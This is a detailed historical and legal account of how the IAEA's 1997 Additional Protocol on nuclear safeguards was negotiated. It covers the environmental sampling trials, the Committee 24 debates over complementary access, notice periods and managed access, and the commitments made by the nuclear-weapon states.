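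The advisory group had proposed that the IAEA might check spent reactor fuel less often if it became better at finding secret reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from that fuel. Van Moyland notes that the IAEA could offer this reduction only once all the new measures were in place, including those that needed new legal authority. States with large nuclear industries therefore had to accept more intrusive access before they could expect fewer routine visits. Several governments also regretted that the programme's cost figures were little more than estimates.

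### The field trials

By February 1995 the IAEA was running trials in 12 countries to establish whether environmental sampling was feasible and affordable as a regular part of inspection. Specialised laboratories were analysing the results. Inspectors had already used swipe samples in Iraq and North Korea. Canada took part in the programme's trials, and South Korea had offered to.

The Secretariat concluded that samples taken at or near a nuclear site could provide strong evidence that nobody was doing undeclared work there. It reached no conclusion about sampling at longer distances, such as on public land, which mattered more for finding a site like Al Tarmiya, far from any declared plant. Britain had already doubted that long-range sampling would be accurate enough. In December 1994, China was disappointed that the programme's last progress report still left significant questions about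 the trials open.

Sampling also raised practical problems. A stray particle from another sample can lead to a false accusation, so the IAEA built a "clean" laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. It also arranged for laboratories to analyse samples without knowing where they came from. Inspectors began taking baseline samples to record the traces already present at a site, so that they could recognise new ones. Iran worried about confidentiality when samples went abroad. Samples from "hot cells", the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material, caused confusion in Canada in late 1995. Van Moyland concludes that the IAEA, governments and plant operators needed to communicate better about what the new measures involved.

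### Part 1 and Part 2

In February 1995 the Secretariat presented its combined proposals and asked the Board to confirm the purpose of comprehensive safeguards agreements. In March the Board declared that safeguards should verify that states' declarations were correct and complete, a broad reading of the IAEA's duty that some lawyers still dispute. The Secretariat had proposed that the system give "maximum assurance" that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities, but the Board settled for "credible assurance".

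The Board did not say which new measures the duty justified. It could have issued a declaration interpreting the existing agreements broadly enough to cover all the measures. The Secretariat advised against going beyond what the agreements clearly implied, because each was a contract between the IAEA and a state, and the IAEA could not interpret it alone. The IAEA could ask states to admit inspectors voluntarily, but a state could withdraw its permission at any time. France, speaking for the European Union, said that measures beyond the existing agreements would require an explicit and voluntary commitment from each state.

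In May 1995 the Secretariat divided its proposals into Part 1, which it thought the IAEA could carry out under its existing authority, and Part 2, which it thought needed new authority.

Environmental sampling shows how the reasoning worked. INFCIRC/153 does not mention swiping walls for dust, but paragraph 74 lets inspectors use surveillance measures and "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible", and paragraph 6 requires the IAEA to take account of new technology. The field trials supported the legal case by providing evidence that the method was feasible. The IAEA could use it wherever inspectors were already entitled to be, whether for a routine inspection, a special inspection or a check on a plant's design. But paragraph 74 covers only what inspectors may do once they are inside, so it gave them no right to enter other buildings.

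The same distinction ran through the other measures. The table gives examples from the Secretariat's legal evaluation of 1996, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint.

| Subject | Part 1: existing authority | Part 2: new authority |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental sampling | Where inspectors already had access | At the additional places that a protocol would open |
| Unannounced visits | At agreed strategic points | Elsewhere on the site, during an inspection or design check |
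| Research | Work with nuclear material at declared places | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material |
| Uranium | A description of activities involving nuclear material | Location and output of mines |
| Future plants | Early design information | Plans for developing the fuel cycle |
| Inspectors' travel | Multiple-entry or long-term visas | Simpler approval of individual inspectors |

The Secretariat put visas in Part 1 because INFCIRC/153 already allowed some unannounced inspections, and an inspector who must first apply for a visa can hardly arrive unannounced.

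In June 1995 the Board took note of Blix's plan to carry out Part 1 and urged states to cooperate. By the end of 1996, according to van Moyland, the IAEA was making unannounced inspections at centrifuge plants and setting up cameras that sent encrypted pictures to Vienna.

These measures improved inspections at declared sites. At Al Tuwaitha, swipe samples might well have detected traces of the secret work in neighbouring buildings. Part 1 would have helped much less at Al Tarmiya, which the IAEA could still have visited only through a special inspection or by invitation.

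### Objections to Part 2

Germany and Japan resisted Part 2 most, and Belgium, Spain and South Korea also reportedly had reservations. They objected mainly to giving inspectors access to places that held no nuclear material, and information about them. Companies feared losing commercial secrets in research and manufacturing. Germany also said such visits would conflict with its constitutional law on searches of private property.

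Van Moyland answers that the Chemical Weapons Convention already provided for challenge inspections anywhere, including these places, and that tax, customs and safety inspectors surely had intrusive powers too. Managed access could protect secrets. Her reply is strong on secrecy but weaker on searches, because domestic inspectors work under national law and national courts can restrain them. Canada and New Zealand argued that stronger safeguards would help industry by giving buyers and sellers more confidence in nuclear trade.

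In June 1995, Brazil pointed out that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, whose business might be mostly unrelated to nuclear energy. If the state had to list them all and inspectors could visit every place on the list, all of these companies would be open to inspection. The Secretariat replied that it did not expect to ask for access to such manufacturers. Rosenthal and colleagues warn that this reassurance could lead the IAEA to lose the use of a new power, as it had with special inspections.

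Several governments wanted to allow the new visits only when the IAEA could point to a question or an inconsistency in a state's declaration. Brazil and China wanted to allow them only for an inconsistency. Van Moyland thought that requiring a reason would defeat the purpose, because giving one amounts to an accusation, and the state could dispute it while clearing out the building. Routine visits to every state, however good its reputation, would carry no such stigma. She added that the IAEA could not afford to make them often, so the burden on industry would be small.

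The Group of 77 feared that inspection would take money from the technical help its members received from the IAEA. Sudan, Thailand, Indonesia, Egypt and Tunisia all raised the need to protect this assistance or to apply the measures to all states. Algeria's representative complained in 1996 that developing countries would once again "bear the brunt" of new constraints. Non-nuclear-weapon states with large industries also complained of unequal treatment, since their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would escape the extra paperwork and visits. The United States, Britain and France offered to accept some of the measures at plants that the IAEA chose under their voluntary offers.

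### The draft protocol of 1996

The Secretariat circulated a first draft of a protocol in November 1995. After the Board discussed a second draft in March 1996, the IAEA recorded continuing "divergences of view" over several Part 2 measures. Blix submitted the formal text to the Board's June meeting as an annex to report GOV/2863.

Under this draft, a state would make an "expanded declaration" covering its mines, its fuel-cycle research, the buildings on its nuclear sites and the manufacture of specified equipment. Inspectors would have "complementary access", meaning visits outside routine inspection, with rights that grew weaker the further they went from nuclear material:

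- They could go anywhere on the site of a nuclear plant, and to other declared places that held uranium or thorium, such as mines.
- They could ask to visit declared research centres and equipment workshops, subject to the state's constitutional rules on property and searches.
- They could ask to take environmental samples at other places, subject to the same rules.
- They could visit any further place that the state chose to offer.

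So even the Secretariat's draft gave the IAEA no general right to search a country. The Secretariat did try to recover some of what states had cut in 1993 by asking for reports on imports of equipment as well as exports. The draft also allowed the Board to add items later, and its list of specified materials included at least three dual-use ones: beryllium, boron-10 and tritium.

The Secretariat had already given up other proposals. In early 1995 it had asked for information on commercial, industrial and military activities near nuclear sites, and on nuclear research at universities, but by May it had dropped both requests. Nobody on the Board had spoken against reporting the activities near nuclear sites. Van Moyland says the Secretariat dropped a related proposal, for access to buildings near nuclear plants, because of Germany's constitutional objection. Mayhew says the long consultations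 gave governments a sense that the reforms were their own. The consultations also gave each government many chances to have a measure removed before it reached a formal text.

The Board debated the draft for twelve hours over two days. After five years of discussion, the United States wanted to adopt it immediately. Most others wanted to go through the wording first, and on 14 June 1996 the Board set up a committee, open to all IAEA members, to negotiate a protocol based on the Secretariat's text.

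## The negotiation of 1996 and 1997: who would be bound

The new body was called Committee 24 because it was the twenty-fourth committee the Board had created. Under the Board's chairman, it met in July and October 1996 and in January and April 1997. It began with the Secretariat's draft and worked through three more that the chairman wrote. The Board approved the result without changes at a special session on 15 May 1997.

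Rosenthal and colleagues reconstruct the talks from the committee's official records. These summaries leave out the private conversations in which delegates dealt with many of the hardest points, so they are better evidence of what each government argued for than of why it made concessions.

### Whether the IAEA needed new powers

Governments first had to decide whether they needed a new legal instrument. In February 1995 the Secretariat had described two readings of the existing safeguards agreements. On the broad reading, the IAEA's duty to check for undeclared material implied whatever powers it needed to do so. On the narrow reading, the IAEA had only the powers an agreement expressly gave it.

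Spain leaned towards the broad reading. It cited Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which parties interpret a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its terms and in the light of its object and purpose. The purpose of a safeguards agreement is to keep nuclear material out of weapons, and Spain thought all the proposed measures served that purpose. In its view, the Board or the General Conference could simply issue a declaration if governments agreed. Egypt preferred the narrow reading. Germany argued in December 1995 that special inspections already gave the IAEA an effective way to handle serious cases, and that the agency needed a new "safeguards culture" more than new powers.

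The Secretariat suggested in May 1995 that each state could choose how to grant the extra authority, by a protocol, an exchange of letters or an addition to its Subsidiary Arrangements. The United States liked this because it avoided a debate about where the IAEA's existing powers ended. The European Union wanted identical, binding instruments with the same legal force as the safeguards agreements. Governments settled on a single protocol, and Committee 24 never debated the question of authority.

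Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) cites this record to support a narrow view of the IAEA's powers. The record does show governments acting as if the IAEA needed their permission to go to new places. But Rosenthal and colleagues think the governments also wanted to avoid a long argument that might settle nothing, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought the law was. The Board had also declared in March 1995 that safeguards should verify that states' declarations were complete, and by 1996 governments were negotiating over how the IAEA should do that.

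### The demand for universality

Of the 32 governments that spoke in the Board's debate of June 1996, 28 mentioned "universality". Most of them wanted the nuclear-weapon states and states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept at least some of the new measures. Japan asked for a legal document that would make all states share the responsibility equally. Brazil suggested that no protocol should take effect until 50 or 60 states had concluded one.

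The Secretariat had written its draft only for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. India wanted to keep that limit, while Egypt wanted the protocol to apply to every state. Spain proposed that states without comprehensive agreements select the provisions relevant to them. Spain reasoned that the IAEA would look for secret activities only in states that had promised to declare everything, but would need other countries' help to find those activities.

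The dispute began over the model protocol's title. Argentina, Brazil, Germany and Greece proposed removing its reference to comprehensive safeguards agreements so that any state with a safeguards agreement could use the model. Most of the committee agreed in October 1996, but the nuclear-weapon states sided with India against the change. By January 1997 most of the nuclear-weapon states had decided to accept some of the measures, and Russia and Britain supported changing the title. Only Cuba, India and Pakistan still had reservations.

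Belgium had meanwhile proposed a foreword in which the nuclear-weapon states would identify the measures they could apply. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, delegates recognised that acceptance by important non-nuclear-weapon states such as Germany and Japan was linked to what the nuclear-weapon states did. When the January session began, the chairman told delegates that the nuclear-weapon states were considering how both groups could make their commitments with "a certain degree of parallelism". The nuclear-weapon states would announce their positions at the Board meeting that was to approve the protocol, so that the other governments would know those positions before they decided.

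Britain then presented a text that the five nuclear-weapon states had worked out together. Under it, each would choose the measures that it thought could help prevent proliferation and were consistent with its duty not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Britain and the United States warned that the five would go no further. Australia wanted them to consult the IAEA before choosing, and to include measures that would make safeguards more efficient, such as easier visas for inspectors. The committee kept the reference to efficiency over China's objection, but dropped the requirement to consult, which China and Russia opposed. Japan was disappointed, but noted that the IAEA could still offer its opinion.

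India, Pakistan and Cuba, which had safeguards only on particular items, opposed any mention of states in their position. About three-quarters of what they said in the committee concerned this objection. The other states insisted on a sentence about additional protocols with states "that are prepared to accept" some of the measures. The words "that are prepared" made acceptance voluntary, and Egypt, Syria and Jordan asked the committee to delete them. India wanted the whole sentence removed, but it defended those words because they at least left it free to refuse.

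In the final foreword, the Board asks the Director General to negotiate on different terms with three groups of states. A protocol with a state that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement must contain all the measures in the model protocol. A protocol with a nuclear-weapon state contains the measures that state has chosen, and a protocol with any other state contains those it is willing to accept.

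### What the nuclear-weapon states offered

The five made their statements at the Board's special session on 15 May. The American delegation read a letter from President Clinton, who promised to accept the whole protocol and make it legally binding. The United States would apply every provision except where it involved information or places "of direct national security significance". According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an article-by-article analysis of the American protocol, federal agencies decide when to use this exclusion, guided by principles developed for the purpose.

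France and Britain offered, in detailed papers, to apply the measures to activities involving a non-nuclear-weapon state. Their protocols would be legally binding and allow complementary access. Russia and China also limited their offers to activities connected with non-nuclear-weapon states, but did not offer complementary access. All five nuclear-weapon states later brought protocols into force.

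These offers gave the IAEA little power to check the five themselves. The treaty lets them have nuclear weapons, so finding an undeclared weapons plant in Russia would not have been evidence that Russia had broken its promise. Russia also argued that monitoring the many nuclear sites in the five states would be very expensive. According to the analysis of the American protocol, the protocol's purpose is to help the IAEA get better at finding undeclared activities in non-nuclear-weapon states. Even the Russian and Chinese offers could help with that, since they covered dealings with countries where the IAEA was looking for secret programmes.

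Rosenthal and colleagues judge that the Board could not have reached a consensus without these commitments, and the record supports this fairly well. At the committee's last meeting, Japan and Germany stressed that the Board would decide in light of what the nuclear-weapon states offered, and the committee's report asked the Board to take those positions into account. Neither government is on record as threatening to block the protocol, but both had a strong interest in equal treatment because of their large civilian industries. The American offer did the most to meet this concern because it covered ordinary American companies. The Russian and Chinese offers did much less, and the Board approved the protocol anyway. The non-nuclear-weapon states seem to have needed some sign of shared effort, but they did not insist on equal burdens.

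### How the protocol fits with existing agreements

Committee 24 argued almost until its last meeting about how a protocol would relate to the underlying safeguards agreement. The Secretariat's draft made the protocol "an integral part" of the agreement. Germany, Belgium and Japan liked this wording, while Britain, France and several other European states preferred "additional and supplementary".

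The Secretariat said the legal effect would be the same. The United States suggested that the real dispute was about Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which is a party to safeguards agreements alongside its member states. The Europeans worried about which duties would fall to Euratom and which to national governments. The committee removed both phrases and recorded separately that the text did not prejudge how Euratom and its members would divide the work. Germany accepted this after the Secretariat confirmed its understanding of the law for the record.

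The United States was more concerned that a new agreement might weaken the old one, so it wanted a clause preserving the IAEA's existing rights. Australia agreed. Germany replied that the protocol's contents would determine which of the older provisions still applied in full. Under the final Article 1, the provisions of the safeguards agreement apply to the protocol where they are relevant to it and compatible with it. If the two conflict, the protocol prevails.

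A state must therefore have a safeguards agreement before it can conclude a protocol. The IAEA also keeps its right to request special inspections, which the protocol does not mention, and the Board can still report a state to the Security Council. A government can decline a protocol, but once a protocol is in force, it lasts as long as the safeguards agreement, so the government cannot drop it and keep the rest of its safeguards. This may well have made cautious governments slower to accept one.

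### Searches of private property

Safeguards agreements contain no exceptions for national constitutions. They had not needed any, because nuclear plants are heavily regulated and a government can usually order their operators to admit inspectors. But the protocol would also cover private laboratories and workshops that handled no nuclear material, and a government might not have the authority to make them do the same. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the committee could either weaken the protocol considerably or require states to extend their control over private business.

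In July 1996 Germany proposed that states' duty to report information should be subject to their own laws. Belgium suggested similar wording. The Secretariat objected that this would leave a state free to pass laws that neutralised the protocol. It added in October that a state joining an international agreement undertakes to bring its law into line with it, and cannot use that law to excuse a breach. Australia made the same argument about access, with support from the United States, France, the Netherlands, Turkey, New Zealand and Greece.

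Spain accepted that international law came first, but said the draft conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. It wanted strict duties for activities under state control and a duty of best efforts for the rest. Japan supported this distinction. Britain proposed the words "every reasonable effort", which would meet the concern without mentioning constitutions.

The chairman used this approach for information about private research. States would have to report research that the government funded, authorised or controlled, but need only make every reasonable effort to report the most sensitive private work. The United States and most other speakers had opposed this distinction, but nobody objected in January. When Algeria asked again for an exception based on national legislation, Germany, which had begun that argument, now took the opposite side and answered that countries would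 generally have to adapt their laws to the protocol.

On access, however, Germany asked for more, proposing in January 1997 that states take account of constitutional limits on searches at every location, including those with nuclear material. Belgium, Chile, Algeria and Saudi Arabia supported the proposal, but 17 states, among them the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Mexico, opposed it, and the committee rejected it. At places without nuclear material, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA without delay "through other means". Germany had suggested this wording. Australia had wanted "all possible measures", and Mexico had warned in the debate on private research that "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and might create loopholes.

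Egypt also wanted the preamble to mention constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". Chile, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Algeria supported Egypt, but the committee removed the paragraph after 17 states, this time including Germany, spoke against it. The preamble instead requires the IAEA to respect "the rights of individuals". Germany had first suggested that phrase. The United States initially opposed it but later put it into the text the committee adopted.

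Under the compromise, a government cannot answer a request simply by citing its constitution. It must explain that it cannot provide access and then offer something else. The chairman said that "every reasonable effort" meant a serious obligation, and several governments agreed that the phrase carried considerable legal weight. But the text does not define what effort is reasonable, so a government that wants to delay can argue about what the phrase requires.

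### Why states may decline

Each protocol is an agreement between one state and the IAEA and needs the consent of both. The Secretariat planned it this way from the start, and nobody in Committee 24 proposed a duty to accept. Two late changes to the foreword hint at such a duty. Algeria had the words "willing to" removed from a phrase about states strengthening safeguards, and the final text refers to protocols "that are to be concluded". Rosenthal and colleagues call any implied obligation "at most ambiguous" because the committee never discussed it.

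The Board probably could not have made the measures compulsory by adopting Spain's idea of a declaration. A treaty's purpose can help settle the meaning of a doubtful phrase, but paragraph 76(c) is clear about where routine inspectors may go, so a declaration could hardly have opened undeclared places to them. A state that rejected the Board's interpretation could have taken the dispute to arbitration. Many of the governments whose support the Board needed had also said they wanted to give explicit consent. A declaration might have produced a stronger rule on paper, but some states would probably have refused inspectors entry, leading to a long legal dispute over whether those refusals were violations.

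Another argument that states have a duty to accept the protocol starts from Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each non-nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards in accordance with "the Agency's safeguards system". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Additional Protocol Optional* begins with this wording when it asks whether states without a protocol are right to regard it as optional. If the system now includes the protocol, they may already have promised to accept it. Carlson, in *Additional Protocols as a Condition of Nuclear Supply*, says that in 1997 the Board asked each of these states to conclude a protocol, and Carlson (2026) calls the protocol the treaty's safeguards standard.

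The foreword offers limited support for this argument. In it, the Board asks the Director General to use the model as the standard text for protocols, but does not directly ask any state to sign one. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, a number of states proposed making the protocol a legal obligation. *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that the conference did not endorse this and only encouraged states to conclude protocols. Arms Control Law's *Is the Conclusion of an Additional Protocol Mandatory under the NPT?* (2012) attributes the balanced wording to disagreement about how much Article III requires. Governments would hardly have chosen such mild language if they had agreed that the duty already existed.

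### Why the talks succeeded

Rosenthal and colleagues list the conditions that they think allowed the negotiations to succeed:

- American leadership, with support from the highest level of the US government
- steady involvement by Hans Blix and strong technical work by the Secretariat
- willingness to compromise between states worried about costs and industry and states that wanted a stronger IAEA
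- the offers by the nuclear-weapon states
- outside events, including alarm over Iraq and North Korea, Iraq's loss of influence after its defeat, and encouraging steps by South Africa, China, France, Argentina and Brazil

Because the study is largely the work of US government laboratories, we should be careful with its claim that American leadership was "essential". The claim has some outside support from a 1998 conference paper by Oliver Meier, quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues, who says that Germany stalled until Clinton telephoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl. But the United States did not get its way on much of the content. It had wanted the Secretariat's draft adopted in June 1996 without a committee, and it had opposed weaker reporting rules for private research. The call may have persuaded Germany to accept a protocol, but the concessions on private property also made this one easier to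 accept.

Iraq's part in the outcome is also open to argument. Findlay, in *The Additional Protocol*, compares safeguards to a species that stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly after a catastrophe. Rockwood, in *Model Additional Protocol*, dates the protocol's origins to before the discovery of Iraq's programme. She was the IAEA's negotiator, and *Transcript of Interview with Laura Rockwood* (2006), from the American national laboratory PNNL, introduces her as the protocol's primary author. The shock of Iraq was not enough by itself, because it was more recent in 1993, when the Board would approve only a voluntary reporting scheme.

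Rosenthal and colleagues credit the committee's speed to the five years of preparation before it met. They cannot show that every condition on their list was necessary, because they have no failed negotiation to compare with this successful one. The need for compromise is clearer from the protocol's text. Governments that worried about cost and intrusion accepted the protocol only after the others agreed to narrow it, for example by leaving out dual-use goods and systematic checks on equipment imports.

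## What the 1997 protocol lets inspectors see, and what was cut from the draft

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can ask to visit any place in a country. Outside nuclear sites and other places with nuclear material, they need a specific reason and usually have to give a day's written notice. Their access is therefore more limited than the "anywhere, anytime" inspections people often describe. If a government cannot let them into a place without nuclear material, it may offer another way of answering their question.

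Rosenthal and colleagues trace how Committee 24 turned the Secretariat's May 1996 draft into the model text, INFCIRC/540. The committee often kept a new power but narrowed the conditions for using it.

### What a state must declare

Article 2 lists the information a state must send, and Article 3 sets the deadlines, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and the state then updates it every year.

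Part of the declaration closes gaps that Iraq had used. The state must describe every building on each of its nuclear sites, so Iraq would have had to explain, or lie about, the large part of Al Tuwaitha that inspectors never saw. The state must also report where its uranium mines and ore-processing plants are and how much they produce. This would probably have given the IAEA a figure for the concentrate from Al Qaim, although a state need not account for concentrate as strictly as for purified uranium.

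Governments argued more about activities that involve no nuclear material, and about plans and trade.

| What the state reports | Secretariat's draft, May 1996 | Objection | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government research without nuclear material | Description, status and location | Egypt and Slovakia wanted to leave out all research without nuclear material | General description and location |
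| Private research without nuclear material | The same details, for enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment only | Germany and Japan said governments often lacked this information | "Every reasonable effort" to report work in these three fields |
| Manufacturing | Location, output and capacity of firms that make, assemble or maintain listed items | Switzerland preferred "a general profile" of the nuclear industry; Argentina wanted to drop maintenance | Scale of operations at each place that does work listed in Annex I |
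| Trade in nuclear equipment | Exports and imports | The European Community had said in 1992 that many countries did not license imports | Exports, with the importer's confirmation if the IAEA asks for it |
| Future plans | Plans for the fuel cycle and research, with locations if known | Germany and Brazil wanted to delete the item | General plans for the next ten years, once the authorities have approved them |

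Germany told the Board in December 1995 that many separate bodies in industry and science did its nuclear research, and that most of them did not have to register with the state. Under the final rule, a state does not have to declare a private company that designs reactors or develops reactor fuel without using nuclear material. It should declare a private workshop that tests centrifuge rotors, but it need only make a reasonable effort to find out about it.

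This loophole is probably smaller than it looks, since governments run most weapons programmes. The committee's chairman agreed with Britain that the firm duty to report covered all research with any link to the state, wherever it took place. A government therefore could not honestly leave out a secret laboratory because it was in a company's name.

The IAEA can also ask about activities just outside a nuclear site if it thinks they may be connected with the site, and the state must again make every reasonable effort to answer. The abandoned facility outside the fence at Pelindaba in South Africa shows why this is useful.

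### Which places inspectors may visit, and for what reasons

In its drafts, the Secretariat specified where inspectors could go but mostly not for what reasons. Several governments, including Japan and Egypt, still wanted to limit complementary access to resolving questions and inconsistencies. Australia replied that inspectors also had to check whether a state's declared programme matched the nuclear material it held or could produce. The United States wanted largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites, where a state could do secret work in an ordinary building. It also said the IAEA would be "fighting the last war" if it could not deal with undeclared sites.

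In January 1997 the chairman combined his own text with a German proposal. Under the resulting rules, in Articles 4 to 6, inspectors' access to a place depends mainly on whether the state has declared nuclear material there.

| Place | Reason for the visit | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | To make sure there is no undeclared material or activity | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No exception |
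| Other declared places with nuclear material or ore, such as mines | The same | Look around, count, measure and sample the material, check records, take environmental samples | No exception |
| Closed nuclear plants | To confirm that they are out of use | As on a nuclear site | No exception |
| Declared research centres, workshops and import locations without nuclear material | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, check production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way |
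| Any other place the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not settle the matter | Every reasonable effort, at a neighbouring place or in another way |

The IAEA can visit places with nuclear material without suspecting anything. It chooses which ones to visit, and the committee rejected a German suggestion that it might pick them by random sampling. To visit anywhere else, it must have a question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, or have found an inconsistency. Some governments tried to remove the word "complete", which would have let the IAEA ask about workshops a state had listed but not about one it had left out.

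South Korea proposed a limit that would have been just as damaging. It wanted the IAEA to request environmental samples at these other places only on the basis of the state's own information or what inspectors had seen on a visit. That would have excluded newspaper reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. The Secretariat objected and no other state supported the idea, so the IAEA may use any information it has. The committee also rejected Brazil's demand that an inconsistency be "significant", because the word would have given states a reason to argue about every request.

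Article 4 also says that the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the declaration. The protocol does not define these words, and some delegates could not tell the difference between them. Many governments thought the audit of nuclear material had become a mechanical routine and did not want the same for laboratories and factories. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that the IAEA should not try to reach a statistically sound conclusion about every item in the declaration, although it does try to do so for stocks of nuclear material.

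The ban spares companies many visits, but the IAEA must therefore take much of the manufacturing list on trust. Inspectors cannot tour every workshop in turn, so they visit one only when something looks wrong, and a visit implies suspicion. Van Moyland had warned about this before the talks began.

### Notice and new techniques

The Secretariat proposed 24 hours' notice for most places and none for places on a site where inspectors were already working. Belgium, Japan, Germany and Egypt asked for at least 24 hours everywhere, and Egypt and Syria later asked for 48. The objection was partly practical, because the officials escorting inspectors might not have a key to a building that held no nuclear material.

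The Secretariat answered that it would be unreasonable to make an inspector in a control room wait a day to find out what is behind a door, but that some notice might be fair for a locked building next door. In the field trials, inspectors who asked to see another place on a site got in within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases.

The final protocol requires the IAEA to give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit, or at least two hours for a place on a site that inspectors are already visiting. The two hours can be shorter in "exceptional circumstances", and the IAEA decides what is exceptional. Japan suggested "hot pursuit" as an example. The Secretariat found that too dramatic and wanted the exception to cover an inspector who simply saw something he did not understand. The IAEA must give notice in writing, with the reasons for the visit and what inspectors will do. Visits take place in working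 hours, and the state's representatives may accompany the inspectors.

In 24 hours, a state could remove documents or small machines, but it could hardly dismantle a plant the size of Al Tarmiya or clean every trace of enriched uranium from the walls. The two-hour rule is much harder to evade, but it applies only on declared sites.

Governments also worried about instruments inspectors might use in future. Six of them, including Spain, Belgium and Algeria, wanted a veto over each new technique. Germany argued that the IAEA should not have to use different methods in different countries, and proposed that the Board approve new techniques instead. Under Article 6, the IAEA must show that a technique works, get the Board's agreement and consult the state. The state can veto a technique only at places it has not declared.

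### Managed access and confidentiality

Managed access protects secrets during visits, much as Brazil has covered its centrifuges during ordinary inspections. The May 1996 draft allowed it for safety and to protect commercial information. Governments then proposed adding many other grounds, including physical protection, national security and classified information. The Netherlands objected that a state could classify whatever it wanted.

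Article 7 allows managed access for three purposes: to prevent the spread of information that would help others make weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercially sensitive information. Germany had pressed for the first because of centrifuge technology, which it had agreed with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands in the late 1950s to keep secret. Germany called this one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, so showing them everything could spread the technology.

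The state decides which information is sensitive, but the arrangements for protecting it must not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is going on at the location. Greece wanted the text to say that the IAEA judges what is necessary. The chairman thought this superfluous because everyone already understood it that way, but a government that later disagreed could point out that the article does not say so. The protocol also does not explain how the state and the IAEA should agree on arrangements when inspectors give only two hours' notice. A state may, but need not, name sensitive places in its declaration beforehand, which the Secretariat said had worked well in the trials.

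Governments were just as concerned about what would happen to information once the IAEA had it. The May 1996 draft said only that the IAEA would keep "a stringent regime" for confidential information. Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on the subject. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Spain wanted the protocol to specify the IAEA's responsibility for a leak, and South Korea proposed an independent commission to monitor the rules.

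Article 15 requires rules on handling information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches. The Board approves these rules and reviews them periodically. The Secretariat had persuaded the committee to leave the details out of the protocol so that it could update them. Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case in which the IAEA had violated its older duty of confidentiality. Governments were therefore guarding against the risk created by handing over more information than before.

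### Sampling over wide areas

Swipe samples work well when inspectors know which building to enter. To find a facility at an unknown location, the Secretariat wanted to collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many points across a region. Mexico called this excessive, and China said nobody had shown it to be feasible. European governments doubted its value where borders were close together and rivers ran through several countries with nuclear industries.

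At Germany's suggestion, the committee put wide-area sampling in a separate article, Article 9. The IAEA may not ask for it until the Board has approved both the technique and the procedures, and must also consult the state. Belgium questioned whether a binding agreement should contain a power whose implications nobody yet knew. The United States answered that legal texts often provide for future possibilities, and the Secretariat noted that the IAEA would not have to amend the protocol if the technology improved.

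In October 2024 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies wrote that the IAEA would still need the Board's approval. Without that approval, inspectors looking for a secret plant depend on a clue such as a satellite image, a tip or an odd purchase.

### Weapons work, dual-use goods and imports

Annex I of the protocol lists the kinds of manufacturing a state must declare, such as making centrifuge rotors. Annex II lists the equipment and materials whose export the state must report, and repeats the list from the voluntary scheme of 1993.

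The draft list for manufacturing also included dual-use materials such as beryllium, which can reflect neutrons back into a bomb's core, and tritium, which can increase a bomb's yield. In January 1997, Canada proposed that the committee delete these materials, and neither beryllium nor tritium is in the protocol's annexes.

The protocol also leaves out work on the weapon itself. The United States had suggested during Programme 93+2 that states report tests of high explosives, but the annexes deal with the production and use of nuclear material, as does the research that states must declare. Scientists could design a bomb and test its explosive parts without using any uranium or plutonium, and Article 2 would not require the state to declare this work, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still forbid it. The omission follows the assumption behind INFCIRC/153 that nuclear material is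 the hardest part of a bomb to get. It also spared governments from tracking goods with many ordinary buyers.

The Board can add items to both lists on the advice of a group of experts open to all members, and a change takes effect after four months. The Board could therefore restore some dual-use items without renegotiating every protocol, if its members agreed. Egypt had wanted each state to approve changes for itself.

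The loss of regular import reports matters more for finding a secret programme. In October 1996, China still supported reports of actual exports and imports. The United States wanted the importer to confirm a delivery only when the IAEA asked, and the committee adopted the US position. If the seller has no protocol and does not report voluntarily, or if a smuggler made the sale, the IAEA has no reported export to ask the buyer to confirm.

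### A hypothetical case

Suppose two countries have protocols in force, and a supplier in one reports that it has sold 50 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite to a company in the other. Graphite this pure can slow neutrons in a reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium, and the buyer's government has declared no such reactor.

The IAEA asks the importing state to confirm the delivery, and the state has 60 days to reply. Before asking for access, the IAEA must give the state a chance to clear up the matter, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit.

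The state might confirm the delivery and say that the company lines furnaces with the graphite. If the IAEA doubts this explanation, it can visit the company on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may look at the furnaces, compare the shipping records with the graphite on site, and take samples. The state can ask for managed access to protect the company's designs. If 30 tonnes are missing, the IAEA would then ask where they went.

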